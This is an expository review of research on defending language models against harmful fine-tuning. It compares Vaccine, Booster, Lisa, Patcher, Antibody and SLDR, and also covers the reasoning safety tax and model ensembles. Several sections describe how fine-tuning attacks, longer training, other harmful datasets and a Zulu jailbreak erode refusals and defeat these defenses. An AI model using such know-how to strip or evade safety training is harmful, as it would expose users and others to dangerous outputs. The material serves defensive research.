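The claim also depends on harmless data doing little damage. Huang and colleagues tested this with film reviews, a narrow task with one-word answers, but broader data can do more damage. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which refusals by Llama2-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo fell sharply within five training steps on standard instruction data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), harmful gradients made the damage worse but were not necessary for it. The models had refused every harmful test prompt before they were trained on 100 harmless instruction examples. Avoiding the examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety lowered the attack success rate from 83.0% to 54.2% for one model, but the rate stayed above 52% for all of them.

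The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Those models had all their weights retrained, whereas Huang and colleagues used LoRA with a small learning rate in the Lisa paper. They trained on 100 harmless examples that other researchers had selected as especially damaging, and the undefended model's harmful score rose only from 33.9 to 34.6.

Vaccine and Booster may also protect against partly different things, since combining them lowers the harmful score. With only 500 alignment examples, Booster alone averaged 45.1 over uploads of various sizes, and Booster with Vaccine's shifts averaged 41.2. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* that Vaccine's shifts mainly make the content of answers safer, while Booster's penalty mainly preserves explicit refusals. They tested this on ten prompts with one run per setting, so Booster's refusal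 rate of 50%, the highest, amounts to five refusals.

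## How well do these defenses hold up under harder tests?

Booster's harmful score of 8.3 comes from a single attack, in which 100 of the 1,000 uploaded examples were harmful. In the same paper, Huang and colleagues vary the size of the upload, the customer's task and Booster's settings. Booster does much worse in some of these tests.

### Larger uploads and other tasks

With 10% of the examples harmful, every defense weakens as the upload grows. The table gives harmful scores for Llama2-7B on the film-review task.

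| Examples in upload | SFT | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 23.7 | 8.3 |
| 1,500 | 63.9 | 53.6 | 33.5 | 20.1 |
| 2,000 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 51.5 | 50.9 |

At 2,500 examples, Vaccine offers almost no protection and Booster no longer outperforms Lisa. A customer who uploads 2,500 examples instead of 1,000 supplies 250 harmful examples instead of 100. The larger upload also raises the number of training steps from 2,000 to 5,000, because each job makes 20 passes over the data in batches of 10. Booster only slows the model's learning from harmful data, so longer training should weaken its protection.

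Booster's worst result on another task came on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and it fits this explanation. The customer's job there makes 100 passes over 700 examples, or 7,000 steps. Booster's harmful score was 36.7, only slightly better than SFT's 40.7, while Lisa's was 14.3. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), who propose a newer defense in *Antibody*, also found that Booster's harmful score rose when they increased the number of passes from 10 to 100 on a mathematics task. But the number of steps may not be the whole cause, since general instructions may also do more damage than film reviews.

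Booster and Lisa are effectively tied across film reviews, news classification, mathematics and general instructions, with averages of 14.63 and 14.98. Booster keeps higher task accuracy, at 60.7% against 57.2%. An appendix to the Booster paper gives different mathematics scores for what should be the same attack (9.5 for Booster and 10.0 for Lisa, instead of 6.4 and 5.1). Using those scores would raise the averages to 15.4 and 16.2, which are still close.

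The Lisa paper includes a more extreme test, in which all 5,000 uploaded examples are harmful. Lisa scored 44.1, SFT 52.6 and Vaccine 53.4. Huang and colleagues conclude that an alignment-stage defense is not enough by itself, because a customer can always add more harmful data.

On the mathematics task with 2,000 examples, using Booster and Lisa together lowered the harmful score to 2.0, compared with 9.8 for Lisa alone and 38.5 for Booster alone. The combination was as accurate on the task as Lisa alone (16.1%) but less accurate than Booster alone (21.3%). Huang and colleagues tested the combination only on mathematics, so it is unclear whether the combination would also fix Booster's failure on general instructions.

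### Sensitivity to settings

Booster can also make a model less safe than it would be with no defense. Its penalty weight, λ, works well at 5 and 20, with harmful scores of 8.3 and 5.2, but the score rises to 23.4 at 50 and 77.2 at 100. Lengthening the simulated harmful step, α, has a similar effect. The score is 4.7 at α = 0.01, 8.3 at the default of 0.1, and 72.4 at 0.5. Huang and colleagues suggest that a very large penalty keeps the model from learning its refusals properly, and that a very long step no longer resembles a real one. Task accuracy stayed near 93% in both failures, so a provider would have to simulate an attack to notice them.

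Booster needs few harmful examples for its own training, but its harmful score dropped sharply between 20 examples (54.0) and 50 (5.1). The default of 5,000 gave 4.0 in this experiment and 8.3 in the main one, so runs with apparently identical settings may differ by several points. Cutting the alignment dataset from 5,000 safe examples to 500 raised Booster's harmful score under the usual attack from 8.3 to 26.6.

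A provider cannot easily fix this by tuning λ and α. Huang and colleagues found that the best values differ by task, but the provider has to choose them during alignment, before it knows which tasks customers will fine-tune for. Huang and colleagues used one pair of values for all four tasks, so their averages already include some of the loss from not tuning for each task.

Lisa degrades more gradually. When Huang and colleagues raised its penalty strength, ρ, from 0.1 to 10, the harmful score fell from 47.4 to 36.3 and task accuracy fell from 96.3% to 94.5%. Changing the split between alignment steps and customer steps from 900/100 to 100/900 raised the harmful score only from 35.3 to 40.9. None of these settings had a higher harmful score than SFT, which scored 51.6.

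Lisa is weaker on harder tasks. On mathematics, it lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9% and the smaller OPT-2.7B's from 6.6% to 2.4%. Mistral-7B's accuracy, however, rose from 24.3% to 28.0%. Huang and colleagues tested Lisa only on models aligned by SFT. They say they lacked the resources to try it with RLHF, which they describe as the state of the art for safety alignment.

### Would filtering the uploads be enough?

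A provider that could remove every harmful example would have little need for a robust model. For the Lisa paper, Huang and colleagues filtered uploads of 5,000 examples with the BeaverTails moderation model, then trained on the remaining examples using either SFT or Lisa. The harmful scores below are averages over five uploads, in which between 10% and 100% of the examples were harmful.

| Training method | No filter | With filter |
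|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.92 | 39.08 |
| Lisa | 39.92 | 34.18 |

The filter alone did about as well as Lisa alone, and the two together did better, scoring 34.18. Aligned models in the Lisa paper start near 34, so that score probably reflects weak initial alignment much more than damage from the upload.

Filtering becomes less effective when most of the upload is harmful. The filter misses 7.71% of harmful examples. When 10% of the upload is harmful, about 39 harmful examples remain among more than 4,300 ordinary ones, and SFT scored 35.0. At 80%, about 308 remain and make up roughly a quarter of the filtered data, and SFT scored 43.2.

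This experiment may overstate how well the filter works, because the same moderation model screens the training data and later judges the answers. If it misses some type of harmful example during screening, it may also miss the harmful answers that the customized model learns from those examples. The group's later Virus paper concludes that guardrail moderation alone is not enough to stop harmful fine-tuning.

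### When the attacker controls the training

In all of these tests, the provider runs the customer's fine-tuning job, so it can limit the number of steps, filter the data and require Lisa. A developer that releases a model's weights publicly gives up this control. An attacker can then train for as long as they like, change every weight instead of a small LoRA add-on, and leave Lisa out. Only changes already built into the weights, such as those from Vaccine or Booster, can still help.

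Other researchers had shown that two alignment-stage defenses, TAR and RepNoise, can fail under some attacks. RepNoise tries to turn the model's internal representations of harmful text into random noise. In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues concede that these failures may expose a general weakness of alignment-stage defenses. They argue that research on such defenses should continue even though the defenses may face more sophisticated and less predictable attacks. This is a fair case for more research, but it gives developers little reason to rely on an alignment-stage defense alone.

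Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attackers can bypass TAR and another defense, SEAM, without fine-tuning. They did not test Vaccine, Lisa or Booster.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) tests Vaccine and Booster against an attacker who can change every weight. The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University, aligned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, then trained all its weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of answers that a judge model gives the worst of five harmfulness ratings. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate was 56.0% with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alignment and no added defense, 57.4% with Booster and 72.6% with Vaccine.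 Booster's result had a standard deviation of 6.4 points over five runs, so it was indistinguishable from the result with no defense.

The Tsinghua team attributes such failures to simulated attacks that are too short. Booster prepares the model for a single harmful step, while a real attack takes thousands. Their own method, Patcher, first trains a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in its weights, δ. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to minimize

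αL(w + δ) + (1 − α)L(w)

where w is the model's current weights and L is the loss on the alignment dataset. The first term trains the model to keep refusing even after the attack has shifted its weights by δ, and the second preserves its refusals as it stands. The weight α is 0.5 here and has nothing to do with Booster's α. Patcher repeats the whole cycle 15 times, with a new δ each time.

The team also proves a bound on the error from simulating too short an attack. For a small learning rate η, the relative error in the gradient that guides the defense is at most about

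η[M₁T + M₂G(T − S)]

where T is the number of steps in the real attack, S is the number in the simulated one, and M₁, M₂ and G are constants that depend on the two losses. Lengthening the simulation shrinks the second term, which reaches zero when S = T, but the first term remains. The proof assumes that the simulation uses the attacker's own data and learning rate, which a real developer would not know.

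Computing a new 300-step attack for every update would take far too long, so Patcher reuses each δ many times. Alignment then takes 2.25 hours, compared with 3.32 for Booster and 1.00 for SFT, but the reuse weakens protection. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 8.8% when each δ was used for 200 steps, 11.0% for 500 and 18.2% for 1,000, the setting in the main experiments.

Even at 18.2%, Patcher's rate is far below Booster's 57.4%. But when the attack used a different harmful dataset, Toxic-DPO, Patcher's rate was 71.4%, compared with 76.1% for SFT. Patcher's protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Long simulated attacks therefore seem to help mainly when they resemble the real attack.

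### Newer defenses for providers

Antibody, released in March 2026, is for a provider that controls the customer's training. Its alignment stage uses a version of Booster's penalty whose weight adjusts at every step. It also trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step. During the customer's job, Antibody then gives each example (x, y) a score

r = log[π(y | x) / π(refusal | x)]

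where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the customer's answer y to prompt x, and π(refusal | x) is the probability that it gives a standard refusal. An aligned model should find a refusal likelier than a harmful answer, so harmful examples should get low scores. Within each batch, an example's influence is proportional to exp(r/τ), where τ controls how strongly the scores matter. With τ = 1, for instance, an ordinary example with a score of 2 would have about 55 times the influence of a harmful one with a score of −2.

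Nguyen and colleagues compared Antibody with the earlier methods on Llama2-7B, with 20% harmful data. They averaged the results across the same four kinds of task as in the Booster paper.

| Method | Average harmful score (%) | Harmful score on AlpacaEval (%) | Average task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 33.57 | 39.48 | 62.61 |
| Vaccine | 40.86 | 55.94 | 60.04 |
| Lisa | 15.29 | 11.44 | 60.97 |
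| Booster | 19.04 | 36.91 | 65.20 |
| Antibody | 7.04 | 24.18 | 63.51 |

Antibody has the best average but is much worse than Lisa on general instructions. Most of its advantage over Booster seems to come from weighting the customer's examples and from the extra refusal training. On mathematics, the adjustable penalty alone gave a harmful score of 13.0, worse than Booster's 9.1. The weighting lowered it to 4.4, and the refusal training lowered it to 1.2.

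In *SLDR* (October 2026), Zhang, Yuan and colleagues leave the customer's training unchanged and repair the model afterward. They first scale each layer's weights up and down and count how often the model refuses harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "kill time". This identifies the layer that most increases refusals when strengthened and the one that most reduces them. They then train a small LoRA add-on for just those two layers on 100 harmful prompts with safe answers. During use, a router compares the model's internal representation of each prompt with those of known harmful and harmless prompts, and turns on the add-on only if the prompt looks harmful.

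On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SLDR had an average harmful score of 0.08, compared with 1.70 for Lisa and 11.54 for SFT. Zhang and colleagues did not test Vaccine or Booster. Their scores are not comparable with those in the Booster paper because they started from a model that Meta had already aligned and they used a different moderation model as judge.

The choice of layers may matter less than the router. Training all the other layers gave harmful scores of 0.9 on Qwen2.5 and 0.2 on Mistral, compared with 0.2 and 0.1 for the chosen pair. Without the router, accuracy on news classification fell from 84.3% to 72.7%, because the add-on also affected ordinary prompts. SLDR did little against a jailbreak that uses Zulu, a language with relatively little training data. Its harmful score on that test was 61.5, compared with 66.8 for SFT.

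Researchers who propose a new defense also choose the settings for the older ones they compare it with. In the SLDR comparison, Lisa's average accuracy on film reviews was 74.2%, 18 points below SFT. On the same task, Lisa scored 92.3% with Llama2-7B in the Booster paper and 93.4% with Qwen2.5 in Zhang and colleagues' own experiments. The low score may therefore come from settings that did not suit Llama-3.1. Booster's poor result in the Tsinghua experiment could also partly reflect its settings, because Booster is sensitive to λ and α.

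These teams have less reason to favor one older defense over another, so the results they agree on are more credible. Vaccine did worse than SFT in both the Antibody and Tsinghua comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues also confirmed Lisa's large lead over Booster on general instructions.

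## What does safety training cost, and can combining models help?

Safety alignment can make a model worse at other tasks before any customer has fine-tuned it. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures this effect in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The title refers to the loss of reasoning ability. Tekin's first-author work approaches such trade-offs by training several models separately and combining them.

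### The safety tax

The experiments follow a simplified version of how DeepSeek made its R1 reasoning model, released in January 2025. A developer first trains an ordinary model to reason at length, then aligns it for safety. Huang and colleagues skipped the first stage by downloading three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: s1.1, LIMO and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate R1's answers). They report that all three started from the same ordinary Qwen model. For the second stage, they used SFT to train every weight, with five passes over 1,000 safety examples.

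They compared two sets of safety examples. DirectRefusal, which they made, follows each harmful question with the same short reasoning and an immediate refusal. SafeChain, from another group, has long reasoning specific to each question. They then tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of 500 mathematics problems (MATH500). The harmful score again comes from 1,000 BeaverTails prompts. These are the results for s1.1.

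| Stage | AIME24 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH500 (%) | Average (%) | Harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

Reasoning training made the model much more capable but much less safe. DirectRefusal then removed nearly all the harmful answers, but left the model worse at reasoning than the ordinary Qwen model. DirectRefusal may have taught the model to think briefly about everything, since each training pass repeats the same short thought 1,000 times. SafeChain halved the harmful score and lowered reasoning accuracy by only 7.1 points.

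The smaller losses are uncertain. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% is a difference of three problems. GPQA has 198 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about seven points. The harmful score also counts some fairly mild answers. Huang and colleagues' example of a harmful question is a request for a Spanish swear word.

The other two models lost about 15 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal training, and their harmful scores fell to 6.3 and 1.2. SafeChain's effects varied more. The DeepSeek model lost one point on GPQA, and its harmful score fell from 50.7 to 42.1. LIMO lost eight points and became no safer, with a harmful score of 29.5 before and 30.5 after. Huang and colleagues say the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety alignment follows reasoning training, but the LIMO result looks more like a poor match between model and data than an example of that trade-off.

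### Is the trade-off inherent?

Later experiments suggest that much of the tax comes from the choice of safety data. Other models or people usually write the safety examples, and Xie, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* that training on this unfamiliar text damages reasoning. They have the model rewrite the examples in its own words before it trains on them. They keep the original wherever the rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens (word fragments) or comments on the task instead of doing it.

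They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller model from the same family as the one above. Before safety alignment, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks and gave safe answers to 38.3% of prompts on three safety tests.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original data (%) | Reasoning, rewritten data (%) | Safe answers, original data (%) | Safe answers, rewritten data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
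| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting removed about three quarters of the safety tax with DirectRefusal but only a fifth with STAR-1, and reasoning never fully recovered. DirectRefusal may have gained the most partly because rewriting replaced its single stock thought with varied ones. The safety figures also depend on the test. A model aligned with R1-ACT gave safe answers to 98.4% of prompts on the three safety tests, but its harmful score on BeaverTails was 40.

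Xie and colleagues found that reasoning performance fell further as they added more unmodified safety data, and recovered as they raised the share of rewritten data. They also found that 10 examples were enough to produce effective refusals. If that holds, a developer could make safety alignment much shorter, which should also limit the damage to reasoning.

Another approach changes the training steps. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety and reasoning tasks together, using reinforcement learning. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss, g_r the gradient of the reasoning loss and η the learning rate. The safety part of one small step then costs about −η(g_s · g_r) in reasoning performance. The cost is positive only when the two gradients conflict, meaning that their product is negative. In that case, SAVeR² removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

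g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r

For example, if g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−1, 2), their dot product is −1 and the corrected safety gradient is (0, 2). The correction keeps the part of g_s that affects only safety and removes the part that opposes g_r, the reasoning gradient.

Sun and colleagues report better safety with no loss of general reasoning, on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The mathematical guarantee is narrower, because it ignores effects that grow with the square of the step size and covers only the reasoning examples used to compute g_r. SAVeR² picks the examples that conflict least with safety, so the guarantee leaves out the kinds of reasoning most at risk. Still, the *Safety Tax* experiments used no reasoning data in the second stage, and a developer can easily include some.

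Some reasoning models are also among the safest available. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models against a range of attacks. The three safest were GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, all reasoning models. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were among the most vulnerable. Under one type of attack, distillation raised the share of unsafe responses from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 7.9% to 58.6%.

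Li and colleagues also tested four models that can answer with or without long reasoning. On the SorryBench safety test, 16.31% of responses were unsafe with reasoning and 9.30% without. A response counted as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful. When only final answers were counted, the rate with reasoning fell to 10.79%, so most of the gap came from harmful material in the chain of thought. Strong reasoning and safety can evidently coexist, but the ranking doesn't show how much, if at all, alignment weakened these models' reasoning, because Li and colleagues did not compare it before and after alignment.

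### H3Fusion

*H3Fusion* (Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues, 2024) addresses a related conflict in ordinary language models. Training a model to be helpful can make it less safe, and training it to be safe or truthful can make it unhelpful. The method therefore aligns three copies of Llama-2 7B separately and joins them into one network.

The helpful copy trains on 20,000 general instructions, the safe copy on the safe answers in BeaverTails, and the truthful copy on half of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each layer of Llama-2 has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Alignment changes only the feed-forward parts, so the three copies still share everything else.

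H3Fusion keeps one copy of the shared parts and places the three feed-forward parts side by side in every layer as experts. This design is called a mixture of experts. A small router looks at the representation h of the current word and gives each expert a weight G_i(h). The layer's output is

G₁(h)·FFN₁(h) + G₂(h)·FFN₂(h) + G₃(h)·FFN₃(h)

where FFN_i is the feed-forward part of expert i. The router sets the lowest of the three weights to zero, so only two experts are active at a time. The combined model has 15.4 billion parameters, compared with 6.7 billion for one copy. Tekin and colleagues then fine-tune it on a mixture of the three datasets, with two additions to the usual loss.

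The gating loss trains the router to choose the expert that matches the prompt. It is the average over all layers of −log q, where q is the weight the router gives to the matching expert. If the router gives the safety expert a weight of 0.9 on a harmful prompt, the loss for that layer is 0.11. At a weight of 0.3, it is 1.20. This training worked for the helpful and safe experts, but TruthfulQA prompts mostly activated those two together instead of the truthful expert.

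The regularization loss adds up the sizes of each expert's weight matrices and multiplies the total by a strength γ, which can differ between experts. Tekin and colleagues present γ as a way to tune the model's behavior. Stronger regularization of the safety expert produces more unsafe answers. The penalty pulls the weights toward zero and away from the values the expert learned during alignment. Lisa's proximal term, by contrast, penalizes distance from a saved checkpoint. If alignment set a weight to 0.8, H3Fusion's penalty would push it down, while a proximal term anchored at 0.8 would not.

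Tekin and colleagues illustrate this by asking the model how it would kill someone. With γ at 0.0001 for the safety expert, the model answered that it would never do so, but at 0.1 it described how it would.

### How much does the fusion add?

Helpfulness is how often GPT-4o prefers the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The safety column shows the harmful score, and truthfulness is the share of answers judged truthful multiplied by the share judged informative. The average is (helpfulness + truthfulness − harmful score) / 3, so the highest possible average is 66.7.

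| Model | Helpfulness (%) | Harmful score (%) | Truthfulness (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful copy | 66.52 | 46.00 | 26.89 | 15.80 |
| Safe copy | 59.86 | 33.00 | 32.03 | 19.63 |
| Truthful copy | 6.80 | 3.20 | 41.10 | 14.90 |
| Best other ensemble | 44.00 | 26.40 | 31.08 | 16.23 |
| H3Fusion | 80.00 | 28.80 | 41.73 | 30.98 |

The abstract reports that H3Fusion gains 11.37% over the individually aligned models and 13.77% over other ensembles. These figures are differences in average score, measured in points rather than percentages, and they differ slightly from the table's gaps of 11.35 and 14.75. In the version published at EACL 2026, a language-processing conference, Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) also report a gain of 6.18% over model merging, which blends several models' weights into one model of the original size.

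The truthful copy has by far the lowest harmful score, but largely because its answers are useless. When a user asked for help with their handwriting, it answered "I have no comment." H3Fusion is much more balanced, though it still gives an unsafe answer to more than a quarter of malicious prompts.

A single ordinary copy of Llama-2 7B trained on all three datasets at once is a harder baseline to beat. It scored 72% for helpfulness, 31.6 for harm and 42.79% for truthfulness, which averages 27.7 by the formula above. With the same training settings, H3Fusion averages 29.0. (The preprint reports 27.42 and 28.43, which do not follow from its formula.) About eight of the 11 points by which H3Fusion beats the best separate model therefore seem to come from training on all the data, which needs no experts or router.

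Even the remaining lead is uncertain. Tekin and colleagues say their tables use all 805 helpfulness prompts, but every fusion result is a whole percentage, as it would be with the 100-prompt samples they used for their figures. With 100 prompts, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points. H3Fusion is also slower, taking 3.6 seconds per answer versus 1.5 for a single model, because the test code runs the experts one after another.

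*When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) describes another mixture of experts, whose highest average is 52.47, compared with 30.98 for H3Fusion. Some of its results use newer base models than Llama-2, so the method does not account for the whole difference.

The H3Fusion preprint does not test resistance to harmful fine-tuning, and the published version's abstract does not mention such a test. Its claim of "stronger robustness" refers to the average score. A customer's harmful examples could change the router as well as the safety expert, so keeping safety in a separate expert may not protect it.

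### LLM-TOPLA and focal diversity

Tekin's other 2024 method combines models to improve accuracy, not safety. *LLM-TOPLA* (Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues, 2024) first selects a small group from a pool of existing models, choosing members that tend to fail on different inputs. It then trains another model to resolve disagreements among the group's answers. For open-ended questions, this model reads the question and all the candidate answers and writes a new one. To limit the computation needed for long inputs, most words attend only to nearby words, while the question's words attend to the whole text.

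Tekin and colleagues report gains of 2.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 2.1% on grade-school mathematics over the strongest competing systems. The writing model had only 144 million parameters in the H3Fusion experiments and did much worse. It often repeated fragments of words and scored 12% on helpfulness.

LLM-TOPLA chooses the group by focal diversity, a measure of how rarely the models fail together. To calculate it, take one model as the focal model and look only at the inputs where it fails. P(1) is the chance that a model picked at random from the group, including the focal model, fails on such an input. P(2) is the chance that two different models picked at random both fail. The focal model's score is

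1 − P(2)/P(1)

and the group's focal diversity is the average of this score over all its models.

Suppose, for example, that model A fails on ten inputs, B also fails on four of them, and C fails on none. Two of the three models fail on those four inputs, and only A fails on the other six, so P(1) is (4 × 2/3 + 6 × 1/3)/10, or 7/15. Two models picked at random both fail only if they are A and B, which has a 1/3 chance, and the input is one of those four. P(2) is therefore 4/10 × 1/3, or 2/15, and A's score is 1 − P(2)/P(1) = 5/7. The score would be 0 if B and C failed on all ten inputs, and 1 if they failed on none.

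The measure is older than LLM-TOPLA. *Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, traces it to work by Partridge and Krzanowski in 1997. *Hierarchical Pruning of Deep Ensembles with Focal Diversity* (2023) used the measure to choose three of seven handwritten-digit classifiers. The three together were 97.04% accurate, compared with 96.36% for all seven.

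Choosing a group takes more computation as the pool grows, because the number of possible groups rises quickly. Twenty models can form 1,048,555 groups of two or more. In 2026 work on models that read images, Tekin and colleagues searched a pool of that size in under a minute, using focal diversity and a related measure called Focal-CKA. In a pool of six, they found several groups of two to four models that outperformed all six together. Both measures correlated with the groups' accuracy.

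### Does focal diversity identify better groups?

A high diversity score doesn't guarantee that a group will beat its best member. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) tested focal diversity and four other measures on groups drawn from 30 language models. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, and each group combined its answers by majority vote. In every group, other members correctly answered some questions that the best member got wrong. Yet the vote beat the best member in only 9.98% of the 4,060 groups of three. The figure rose to 18.71% when Kim picked the best member using half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half.

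Groups of three with higher focal diversity gained less from voting, with a rank correlation of −0.537. Capability explains much of this, since the correlation was close to zero (+0.049) once Kim controlled for the best member's accuracy and the group's average accuracy. In groups of four it was −0.138.

However, focal diversity measures something about how models fail beyond their capability. The same two accuracy figures account for 92.2% of the variation in how often models disagree, but only 45.2% of the variation in focal diversity (23.0% on TruthfulQA). The part of focal diversity that accuracy doesn't explain did not reliably predict whether voting would help. How often pairs of models failed on the same questions was a simpler and somewhat better predictor. Groups with more of these shared failures gained less from voting, with a correlation of −0.432 after the same controls.

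Kim's results do not directly contradict Tekin's. Tekin and colleagues measured a group's accuracy, while Kim measured how much the group improves on its best member. LLM-TOPLA also trains a model to combine the answers, which might recover correct ones that a majority vote discards. And Kim's main analysis covers only the 356 of 500 questions for which all 30 models gave a readable answer. The excluded questions were harder, and the models disagreed on them more.

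Selection methods can also weigh accuracy and diversity together. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), by Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, presents a method that chooses each new model for the information it adds to the group. On MMLU, the method started with GPT-4.1, which was 85.0% accurate, and then added Qwen3-235B, at 82.2%. Another method, which penalizes overlap more heavily, added Llama-3.3-70B, at 77.2%.
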